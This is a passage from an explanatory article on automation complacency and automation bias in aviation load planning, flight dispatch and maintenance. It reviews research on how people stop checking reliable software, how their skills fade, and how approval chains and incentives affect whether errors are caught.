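# Automation complacency in AI-assisted logistics and aviation: how reliance on recommendations weakens error-catching, and how to keep human checks working

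## What automation complacency is and whose decisions it affects

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so that people miss its failures or notice them late. Investigators have named it as a contributing factor in several major aviation incidents. It can affect any decision in which a person has to approve a computer's recommendation, such as how to load an aircraft, which route to fly, or whether a worn part can wait until next week.

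According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers. Researchers disagree about whether anything has to go wrong. If only a missed failure counts, a reviewer who checks nothing isn't considered complacent until the system fails. Comparing how often the person checks with how often they should check avoids that problem, but someone has to work out how much checking is warranted.

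A flight's load sheet gives its weight and balance, which the crew uses to calculate take-off settings. Suppose, with invented figures, that one sheet in 5,000 contains a serious error, and that a two-minute comparison with another document would catch 90% of such errors. Checking 5,000 sheets would take about 167 hours and catch 0.9 errors on average, which is about 185 hours per error caught. That time is well spent if the error could make the aircraft's tail drag along the runway, but not if it could only leave the cabin short of meals.

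### The related terms

*Cockpit Automation* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, describes an everyday case of complacency. Pilots who always fly with the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust for them, can quickly lose the habit of scanning their speed. When the autothrottle disconnects, they may not react even to a large speed deviation.

*Automation bias* is giving an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence supports. Someone planning a flight shows it by keeping the software's top-ranked route after two crews have reported severe turbulence there. This can happen even when the planner has read the reports, whereas complacency would be failing to check for them.

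Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two types. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an engineer overlooks an engine's rising oil consumption because the monitoring software raised no alert. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. SKYbrary's *Aircraft Load and Trim* (2025) describes one from July 2020. A Boeing 737-800 crew noticed that the weights and passenger categories on the load sheet differed significantly from those on the flight plan, judged the differences plausible from past experience, and used the load sheet. A fault in an IT upgrade had made the load sheet wrong, but the flight suffered no known harm.

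*Over-reliance* is accepting recommendations that one should reject. A pilot over-relies on a tablet by assuming that a typed weight is right because the tablet accepted it. *Under-reliance* is rejecting recommendations that one should accept, as when a truck planner restores the familiar motorway route every morning although the software's route is faster.

*Skill fade* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, which is different from a lapse of attention. According to SKYbrary, airlines now use manual load sheets so rarely that ground staff and pilots can struggle to remember how to prepare one, and many younger pilots have seldom or never done so. The article recommends completing a manual load sheet once a month.

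### Not looking, and looking without seeing

A reviewer may miss an error because they didn't check for it or because they lacked the skill to see it. Checking lapsed in December 2023, when nobody performed the usual cross-checks on a load sheet before giving it to the crew of a Boeing 737-400 freighter at Amsterdam. The load sheet was wrong, and the crew had difficulty raising the nose on take-off. A pilot who never learned how the balance diagram works, by contrast, could study a manual load sheet for five minutes and still miss an error.

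A reviewer who didn't check properly and one who lacks the skill to find the error can both leave a signature and an uncaught error in the records. One way to tell them apart is to give the reviewer the same document later, with ample time and a warning that it contains a mistake. Someone who now finds it probably hadn't checked properly the first time. Someone who still can't find it has lost the skill or never had it, and a reminder to pay attention won't help.

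The failures also reinforce each other. According to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, people may start to over-rely on a system that consistently performs well, and this can contribute to skill degradation. The July 2020 crew does not fit either description neatly, because they checked, had the skill to notice the discrepancy, and then explained it away. It is hard to tell from outside whether that was automation bias or a reasonable judgment that turned out badly.

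### Three jobs and their approval chains

The *load planner* decides what goes where in the aircraft. Planners usually work with a departure control system, software that turns passenger, baggage, cargo and fuel figures into a load sheet and loading instructions. The planner must make sure that the approved load stays within the weight limits and keeps the aircraft's centre of gravity, the point where it balances, within the permitted range for the whole flight. Staff at a regional centre may do this work, so the agent who hands over the load sheet may have had no part in preparing it.

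Two people check next, under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *CAT.POL.MAB.105 Mass and balance data and documentation*. The person supervising the loading must confirm by signature or equivalent that the load matches the documents, and the captain must accept the documents in the same way. The rule also requires the airline to verify that the computer's output falls within the flight manual's limits. The signatures guarantee less than they seem to, because the captain does not normally inspect the holds and has to take the supervisor's word for their contents.

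The captain has the least time to check the final sheet. A provisional sheet can arrive well before departure, but the final one, with last-minute changes, may arrive by datalink after the aircraft has left the gate. The UK rule requires the airline to set a maximum for such changes and prepare new documents if they exceed it, but sets no minimum time for reading those documents.

The chain needs at least one *independent check*, meaning a check that uses information or reasoning the recommendation did not come from. Re-adding the columns does not qualify because, as the UK CAA's *Gross error checks* (2014) points out, the figures on a system-generated load sheet always add up, even when somebody has typed in the wrong numbers. The guidance suggests comparing the take-off mass with the one on the flight plan, but gives most importance to reconciling the final load sheet with the loading team's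 own report of what went into the holds.

The *dispatcher* is the airline employee on the ground who plans a flight's route and fuel and follows its progress. (SKYbrary uses the same title for the official who oversees loading, a different job.) Flight-planning software supplies a proposed route, altitudes and fuel load, and the dispatcher approves them by releasing the flight. Under the eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, part of the US federal regulations, an airline's domestic or international scheduled flight cannot start without a dispatcher's specific authorisation, unless it is a domestic flight continuing after a brief stop already listed in its release. The dispatcher must also be "thoroughly familiar" with reported and forecast weather on the route, and accepting the software's recommendation does not fulfil that duty.

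The captain checks next and can stop the flight by refusing to sign the release. The eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires both the captain and the dispatcher to sign, and only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2013) makes them jointly responsible for preflight planning, delay and release on domestic flights. But their two signatures amount to one check if both have read only the same software's summary.

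A dispatcher's work on a flight starts well before departure and lasts until landing, because the captain must change the plan if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot finish safely, unless the captain sees no safer course. Dispatchers usually handle several flights at once, so the time they have for each release depends on the weather and the shift. Approval is looser in freight. "Supplemental" operations, which in the US include charters and many all-cargo flights, need a release from the captain or from the person the operator has put in charge of the flight, who need not be a dispatcher. In trucking, a route planner often approves the software's sequence of stops without anyone else reviewing it, and the driver is the next person who could notice a mistake.

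The *maintenance controller* decides whether a defect must be fixed before the next flight or can wait, and whether to act on a predicted failure. Software supplies fault messages, repair histories and, increasingly, forecasts that a part will soon fail. US rules forbid dispatching an aircraft that is not airworthy. They allow flight with broken equipment only under an approved *minimum equipment list*, which states what may be inoperative and under what conditions. The list cannot include equipment that the aircraft's certification requires and that is essential for safe operation in all conditions. A controller may have less than an hour to decide about a defect that a crew reports on arrival, and weeks to decide about a forecast failure.

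The dispatcher and captain check next, because records of the inoperative items must be available to the pilot. People at every step can face pressure to keep the aircraft moving. US accident investigators recommended that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule, and an FAA advisory circular relays that recommendation.

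In maintenance, unlike the other two jobs, an error can leave people with nothing to check. Every flight has a load sheet and a release, but when predictive software fails to flag a deteriorating part, it produces no document for anyone later in the process to sign or refuse.

### How different kinds of software go wrong

Fixed-rule software applies conditions that a person wrote down, such as "with this valve inoperative, the aircraft may fly for three more days." It fails when the rule doesn't fit the case or the inputs are false. It then makes the same mistake every time, so one confirmed error helps people find the others.

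Optimisers search many possible plans for the cheapest one that satisfies a set of constraints. A typical failure is a plan that satisfies every constraint entered but misses one that nobody entered, such as the time the cargo ramp closes. Optimisers also tend to use up slack. According to SKYbrary, many swept-wing jets distribute fuel to keep the centre of gravity near its rear limit in cruise, which reduces fuel burn. Software that minimises fuel will tend towards the same limit, where a weight error that would have been harmless mid-range can put the aircraft outside its limits while the plan still looks in order.

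Learned predictors use patterns in past data to estimate, for example, the chance that a pump will fail within 30 days. They are sometimes wrong even when they work as designed, and they can become less accurate without warning when the fleet or the sensors change. An error in a single prediction is hard to spot, since 4% looks as plausible as 40%. Detecting it requires comparing hundreds of predictions with their outcomes, and a controller deciding about one aircraft rarely has that comparison available.

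Language-model assistants answer in ordinary prose, and might summarise a defect history or find a passage in a manual. They can give a wrong limit as fluently as a right one, and may answer differently when a question is reworded. Anyone who reads only the summary will probably miss a mistake they could quickly find by opening the manual.

Real tools combine these kinds. A load-planning product might feed a learned forecast of baggage weight into an optimiser, then run fixed-rule limit checks on the resulting plan. The limit checks can pass a plan built on a bad forecast, and the planner will then see a green tick.

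### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper that shaped much of the later thinking on this subject. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants and drew some examples from the flight deck. Her argument starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, and they also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

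Taking over from automation requires skill, which decays without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process also suffers, because people retrieve best what they use often and develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback. Operators need to know the current state of the plant as well. Those who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone summoned by an alarm has had no such preparation. A takeover calls for more skill than ordinary running did, because it usually means that something is already wrong.

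Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

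Bainbridge described monitoring a computer that decides faster than a person, and on more factors, as an impossible task. The person cannot verify the computer's reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the firm installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the person should reject its decisions.

These points apply to freight and flight planning to different degrees. The half-hour limit on attention applies least, since planners and dispatchers decide a stream of cases rather than watch a dial. The argument about lost practice applies almost unchanged, as the manual load sheet example shows. The checking task described as impossible is more feasible where a simple outside test exists. For example, people can compare two take-off weights without retracing the optimiser's search.

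Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice where that is impractical, and computer decisions made by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this makes the system somewhat less efficient. She also described a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. This finding bears on *decide-first review*, in which the person records a judgment before seeing the recommendation. She advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Reviewers' trust could also suffer from a *planted error*, a known mistake put into the workflow, under safeguards, to see whether they catch it.

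Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a handful of studies. In a 2017 article also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch argued that the problems remained unresolved, citing later accidents. He had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents. Accidents can show that the failures Bainbridge described do happen, but not how often, or how many human errors the same automation prevented.

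### Degrees of automation

How much of Bainbridge's problem a job inherits depends partly on its *degree of automation*, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering data through recommending to acting. The usual scale comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It has four stages, illustrated here with the three jobs:

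| The machine... | Load planning | Routing | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| gathers information | collects cargo weights | collects winds and airspace closures | records sensor readings |
| analyses it | calculates the centre of gravity | predicts fuel burn on each route | estimates the chance that a pump fails |
| recommends | proposes a position for each container | ranks the routes | advises replacing the pump tonight |
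| acts | sends instructions to the loading team | files the flight plan | books the work and orders the part |

Each stage can also be automated to a different degree. Software may offer several options, offer one, or act unless someone objects. An *override* is a person's decision to replace or change what the system recommended. It takes little effort when the screen shows three routes side by side, but more when the person has to notice a countdown and stop it.

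The degree of automation can also rise in practice while the software stays the same. A dispatcher who releases thirty flights in a shift without opening the alternative routes has in effect let the software choose.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, uses its own scale for AI. Level 0 software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 1 software assists a person, and includes most recommendation tools. EASA says Level 2 systems "automatically take decisions under human oversight", so the person may be supervising decisions the system has already made. Level 3 covers advanced automation, where EASA says the human may be remote or absent. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency's first proposed rules for AI address Levels 1 and 2 and include guidance on human factors.

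## How people stop checking a reliable system

Reviewers usually stop checking gradually. Suppose a load planner compares the take-off weight on each load sheet with the flight plan and finds nothing wrong on 300 flights in a row. Each comparison takes two minutes and has no visible benefit, and the planner also has to answer the phone and deal with late cargo figures for the next flight. The planner starts skipping the comparison on busy shifts, then on ordinary ones. Even when the planner does open the flight plan, they may no longer notice a wrong weight.

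Researchers have evidence for each of these steps, but most of it comes from separate laboratory experiments rather than from studies that follow one group of people through the whole sequence at work.

### Fewer looks at the data

Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as mainly a shift of attention from the automated task to the tasks a person still does by hand. This shift makes sense because manual work stalls without attention, while automated work carries on. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on an indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

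Eye-tracking studies show the same shift on a smaller scale. In research that Gouraud and colleagues review, people looked at the raw data less often when automation was running than when they did the job themselves, and called up fewer of the readings that would have let them test the automation's diagnosis. Merritt and colleagues add that people who missed automation errors had looked at the relevant part of the screen less than people who caught them.

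But getting people to look does not solve the problem. Merritt and colleagues report that complacency persisted when two research teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid seeing it. A log showing that a dispatcher opened the weather page is therefore weak evidence that they took in the information on it.

Incident reports are consistent with this. Mosier and colleagues searched a NASA database of aviation safety reports and found a probable lapse of vigilance in 77% of the incidents where someone suspected over-reliance on automation. This figure doesn't measure how often reliance leads to a lapse, because no one filed a report when pilots relied on the automation and nothing went wrong.

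### Steady reliability and competing work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

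The researchers varied the system's reliability. For some participants, it always detected the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%, while for others it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions that the system missed, compared with about 82% for those whose system's reliability kept changing.

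In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges. They caught the failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. So the poor results in the first experiment came from combining steady automation with other work. Most load planners, dispatchers and maintenance controllers work under that combination all day.

Some participants in the constant-reliability group had a system that was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability itself can reduce checking. The level of reliability also matters. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still caught fewer than people doing the whole task by hand.

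It is less clear what a 20-minute effect implies for someone who has used the same software for three years. Even the more reliable system in the 1993 experiment missed one malfunction in eight. Companies would quickly stop using planning software that failed that often, so professionals go far longer without seeing an error and have far more time to lose the habit of checking.

### Attention that goes nowhere useful

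People do not always use the attention that automation frees for other work. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which Casner and Schooler asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. When automation was high and the pilots did not need to interact with it, they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether people's minds wander more when they trust an automated system. Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervised an autopilot steering around obstacles. In one session of about 50 minutes the autopilot chose the wrong side 40% of the time, and in another it did so 7% of the time. Participants trusted the second autopilot more, but their minds did not wander significantly more often. Their minds did wander more as time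 passed, with unrelated thoughts rising from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. With 16 people the study could have missed a modest effect of reliability, but it does not support the idea that a less trustworthy system would keep people's minds on the job.

People also seem to become less attentive when they have to act less often. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to approve or reject an autopilot's changes for about 90 minutes, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between changes. After longer gaps, people had been scanning the display less and responded more slowly. They also scanned less as the session went on. The comparison with maintenance work is loose, because a controller who receives one predicted failure every two weeks has much longer gaps but isn't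 expected to watch the screen during them.

### Missed events and false warnings

The experiments so far mostly concern omission errors, in which people fail to notice something. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues also studied commission errors, in which people make a mistake by following the automation, and their work established the distinction between the two.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified flight task. Some had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response, and others had only the gauges. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded to 97% of those events. The aid also gave some wrong instructions, and students followed these about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be fully accurate contradicted the aid.

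Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots experienced in highly automated aircraft into a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures the researchers introduced, such as an instruction that did not load correctly into the flight system. The simulator also displayed a false engine-fire message while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who dealt with the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown.

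Because of those false memories, a person who missed an error may sincerely tell investigators that they cross-checked a recommendation when they never did, or when the recommendation influenced what they saw.

Some pilots who shut down the engine after the fire message may have made a defensible choice with little time to think, because ignoring a real engine fire may mean losing the aircraft, while shutting down a healthy engine is usually survivable. The missed instructions are better evidence of weak checking, since the pilots had no comparable reason to leave them wrong.

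### Attention as the common cause

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They say a person's attitudes, their workload and the system's track record together determine how much attention they give the automation's output. Someone who pays too little attention has a poor understanding of the situation, but if the automation is right anyway, they learn that less attention was enough. As a result, a person monitoring a system can miss a failure, and a person making a decision can approve a recommendation without good reason.

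On this account, a person can open the contradicting data and still accept the recommendation because they look at the number without comparing it with anything. The account also explains why workload matters so much in the 1993 experiment.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the studies then available that both experts and novices show both problems, and that simple practice does not remove complacency. Their account is less helpful for predicting when a particular person will slip, because attention is hard to measure in a working office. It also does not easily explain the July 2020 load sheet case, since that crew did pay attention to the discrepancy.

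### More automation, worse recovery

The amount of work the software does also affects how well people cope when it fails. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people's workload tended to fall, and they performed better while the system worked. When it failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well.

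The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In maintenance, that is the step from "this pump has a 30% chance of failing within a month" to "replace this pump tonight". A controller can approve the instruction without thinking about spare parts, the aircraft's schedule or the minimum equipment list, all of which they would have to consider if they saw only the probability.

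Software that recommends actions can still be a better choice than software that only analyzes information. Suppose, with invented figures, that recommendations save four minutes per decision but add two hours to the recovery from each failure. If the software fails once in 1,000 decisions, the firm saves about 67 hours and loses two. If a bad recovery can damage an aircraft, the time saved may not justify the risk. The meta-analysis gives only the direction of these effects, so each firm has to estimate the consequences for its own operations.

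The trade-off may also be weaker outside the laboratory. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find it among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator.

### When skipping a check makes sense

In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers were calling people complacent without showing that they should have checked more. Even someone who divides attention perfectly among several tasks will miss some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. If a system almost never fails, it may be best to check it rarely. Missing a failure therefore doesn't prove that someone checked too little.

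A worked example shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, that a check takes 3 minutes, and that it catches 80% of errors. The chance that any one check catches an error is 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.0008. So the check pays only if

cost of an uncaught error > 3 minutes ÷ 0.0008 = 3,750 minutes.

That is 62.5 hours of work. A 40-minute detour by a delivery van takes far less time than that, so a planner who checks every route for such errors is wasting the firm's time. But a load error that damages an aircraft's tail does harm equivalent to many times those 62.5 hours.

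The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

| What changes | Chance that a check catches an error | Error cost at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0008 | 3,750 minutes |
| Only 1 in 10,000 recommendations is wrong | 0.00008 | 37,500 minutes |
| A tired reviewer catches 20% of errors | 0.0002 | 15,000 minutes |
| The reviewer checks only unusual cases, where 1 in 100 is wrong | 0.008 | 375 minutes |

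The third row is a problem for anyone who runs a review step, because poor checking makes checking less worthwhile. A reviewer who has stopped taking in the data can correctly conclude that the checks achieve little, but the better conclusion may be that the checks need to improve.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, which people often learn only by checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, someone would need to check about 3,000 without finding an error, even if no check ever missed one. The rate can also change. If a faulty data feed raises it to 1 in 50, checking saves time overall when an error would waste more than about 188 minutes, but a planner who never checks has no way to notice the change. Some checks are therefore worth making because they show how reliable the system is, even when they are unlikely to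 save time by catching an error.

Moray and Inagaki were right that a low detection rate alone doesn't prove that people checked too little, and the 1993 experiment had no agreed standard for how often participants should have looked. But some participants had a system that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, which gave them good reason to look often. The difference between constant and variable reliability is also hard to explain as a sensible response to the error rate, because the variable system alternated between the same two reliability levels used in the constant systems.

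Someone who checks rarely because errors are rare and do little harm is not complacent. Disputes about complacency are therefore mostly about particular jobs, and people can settle much of the disagreement by estimating how often errors occur, how much harm they do and what share of them a check catches. Without those estimates, calling a reviewer complacent after an accident is little more than hindsight.

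### When someone else pays for the error

In freight and aviation, the person who checks and the person who suffers from the error are usually different people, though the calculation so far has treated them as the same. The planner spends the three minutes checking, and the crew, the passengers, the customer or the airline bears most of the loss.

Suppose an uncaught error causes 20,000 minutes of lost time in total. Each check then saves an average of 16 minutes (20,000 × 0.0008) and takes 3, so the firm should want it done. But suppose the planner bears only 5% of the loss, through overtime or an unpleasant meeting. Each 3-minute check then saves the planner an average of only 0.8 minutes, so it makes sense for the planner to skip it.

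Time pressure further discourages checking. A late departure is attributed to the planner the same afternoon, while a missed weight error will probably never be noticed. When a manager praises punctual releases but only reminds staff to be vigilant, staff have more incentive to release on time than to check carefully.

A second reviewer can weaken the incentive further. If the planner believes that the captain will catch 90% of errors, the planner's check matters only for the remaining 10%, and the loss from an error that would justify the check rises from 3,750 to 37,500 minutes. The captain may reason the same way about the planner. Because relying on the other looks sensible to each of them, both may sign without checking before the aircraft leaves.

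In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable were more likely to cross-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

### People correcting AI suggestions

More recent experiments use AI suggestions in place of autopilots. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when rejecting a suggestion takes extra work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were.

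To reject a suggestion, half the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right value. Those who had to type missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but there was no difference in accuracy in a fuller statistical model.

Beck and colleagues' accuracy measure counts a missed error and a needless rejection as equally serious. At a load-planning desk, a needless rejection might take ten minutes to resolve, while a missed error might lead to an engine inspection. A rule that prevents some needless rejections but causes an equal number of missed errors could therefore make the review worse without changing its accuracy score.

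In the same experiment, seeing three wrong suggestions at the start, rather than three correct ones, had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. A bonus for the top 10% of performers made no clear difference either. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors, but fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey, and it could not show that the attitudes caused the misses.

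Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. More attention would not have helped much with the last kind. Similarly, a planner who carefully compares every digit will still miss a container that breaks a dangerous-goods rule the planner doesn't know.

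### Cadets and pathologists

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education to see whether people with relevant training do better. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

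Across the trials analysed, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0% of the time. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, so whatever made the cadets less likely to over-rely on the AI did not make them better at accepting good advice.

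Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but their study cannot show that it does. The cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a rough adjustment may not remove the cadets' whole advantage. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets are still students, so the comparison is weak evidence about officers with 15 years of service.

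In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The specialists first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second limit.

The AI made the specialists' estimates more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI did slightly more harm than good when the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a specialist who had been right alone followed a wrong AI estimate. Correct AI advice led a specialist to correct a wrong assessment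 in only 29.

Both can happen through *anchoring*, in which a number a person has seen pulls their own estimate towards it. The specialists gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. A specialist who would have said 20% and then saw 40% might settle on 29%, a moderate change that still reverses the decision. Planners could make the same mistake with a weight estimate near a structural limit.

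Averaging two estimates is sensible when they are independent and equally good, so giving advice half the weight isn't necessarily a bias. But the AI's estimates were sometimes poor, and the specialists discounted the poor ones only partly.

Right-to-wrong changes were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 each. But under time pressure, the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, and the specialists moved further towards the AI's figure. Specialists with more experience moved less. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary variation between two estimates of the same image.

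### From students to professionals

Much of the evidence comes from students and online workers, who are cheap to recruit. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at why experiments on AI advice disagree about automation bias. Nine of the studies they reviewed found it. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks from their own work. A few other studies of such experts did find automation bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

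Five of the nine studies that found the bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the outcome, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the apparent bias is lack of effort. Their explanation is plausible and fits the point above that people skip checks that bring them no benefit. But the 13 studies it rests on also differed in difficulty and design, so they aren't a controlled comparison of experts with novices.

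Experts are not immune. Airline pilots missed about half the failures in the 1998 simulator, and pathologists doing a routine task from their own field changed right answers to wrong ones, as described above. Expertise probably helps most when only someone who knows the job could spot the error. It helps less when the person never looks, because even someone who knows the dangerous-goods rules can't catch a mistake on a page they haven't opened.

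Experiments may also make professionals look better at catching errors than they would be at work. In Beck and colleagues' study, four of the last seven suggestions were wrong. Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice was right, and about half of the AI estimates in Rosbach and colleagues' study contained substantial errors. People who meet an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert. None of these experiments tested what an expert does after 2,000 correct recommendations in a row, a situation similar to that of inspectors looking for rare defects.

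Results from students may overstate the problem because motivation is low, or understate it because sessions are short and errors are frequent. Nobody has a reliable way to correct for both. If people miss 41% of unflagged events in a study, dispatchers won't necessarily miss 41% of bad routes.

The differences an experiment finds between conditions are safer to apply to a workplace than its percentages. In a 1993 study, competing work made people worse at catching failures, and there is no obvious reason a busy operations room would reverse that. It also seems likely that people at work reject fewer suggestions when rejecting one takes extra effort, because professionals have deadlines too. Studies of experts deserve more weight in estimates of the size of the problem, particularly if the experts were doing their usual task with their usual interruptions. For a particular desk, the most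 useful figure is how many errors its own staff catch on an ordinary shift.

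## How skills fade when software does the work

People who check a recommendation carefully can still miss an error if they don't know what a right answer looks like. A load planner may approve an impossible centre of gravity because they last worked one out by hand ten years ago, or because they never have. Most of the evidence on how people lose such skills, or never gain them, comes from pilots, doctors and students.

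### Hand skills and thinking skills

Some skills last much longer than others. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position, doing arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

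Airline pilots fly regularly, but software does much of the thinking for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether pilots' skills fade despite this regular flying. They had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, fly a simulator with different systems switched off.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During arrivals without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make, they left the assigned course on only 1 of 48 occasions. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference could be due to chance. Speed control was worse in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, when pilots in one of the hand-flown conditions missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

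The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. All but one could still set up the older radio equipment. But 7 of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, 6 then flew the wrong heading, and 3 descended below the minimum altitude. Four read out an altitude they had to descend to but did not start descending. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

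Casner and colleagues also turned off the warnings that identify faulty instruments and introduced three faults. The pilots almost always said that something was wrong, but many did not follow this up. When the altimeter lagged, all five pilots who did not cross-check the other altimeters missed their assigned altitude, as did 7 of the 11 who did cross-check. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

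A dispatcher who sees a strange fuel figure similarly has to notice that it is strange, look for other evidence and work out the cause. The simulator results suggest that people can keep the ability to notice a problem but struggle to investigate it and find the cause.

All 16 pilots had trained on the older navigation equipment but no longer practised with it, which fits the idea that they had forgotten. But the researchers had no earlier test results to compare, so some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, also offered no advice, which made the task harder than on a real flight.

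Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who mentally follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills better. The correlation could also arise because distracted pilots make more mistakes in the moment, whatever their skill.

### Recent practice and total experience

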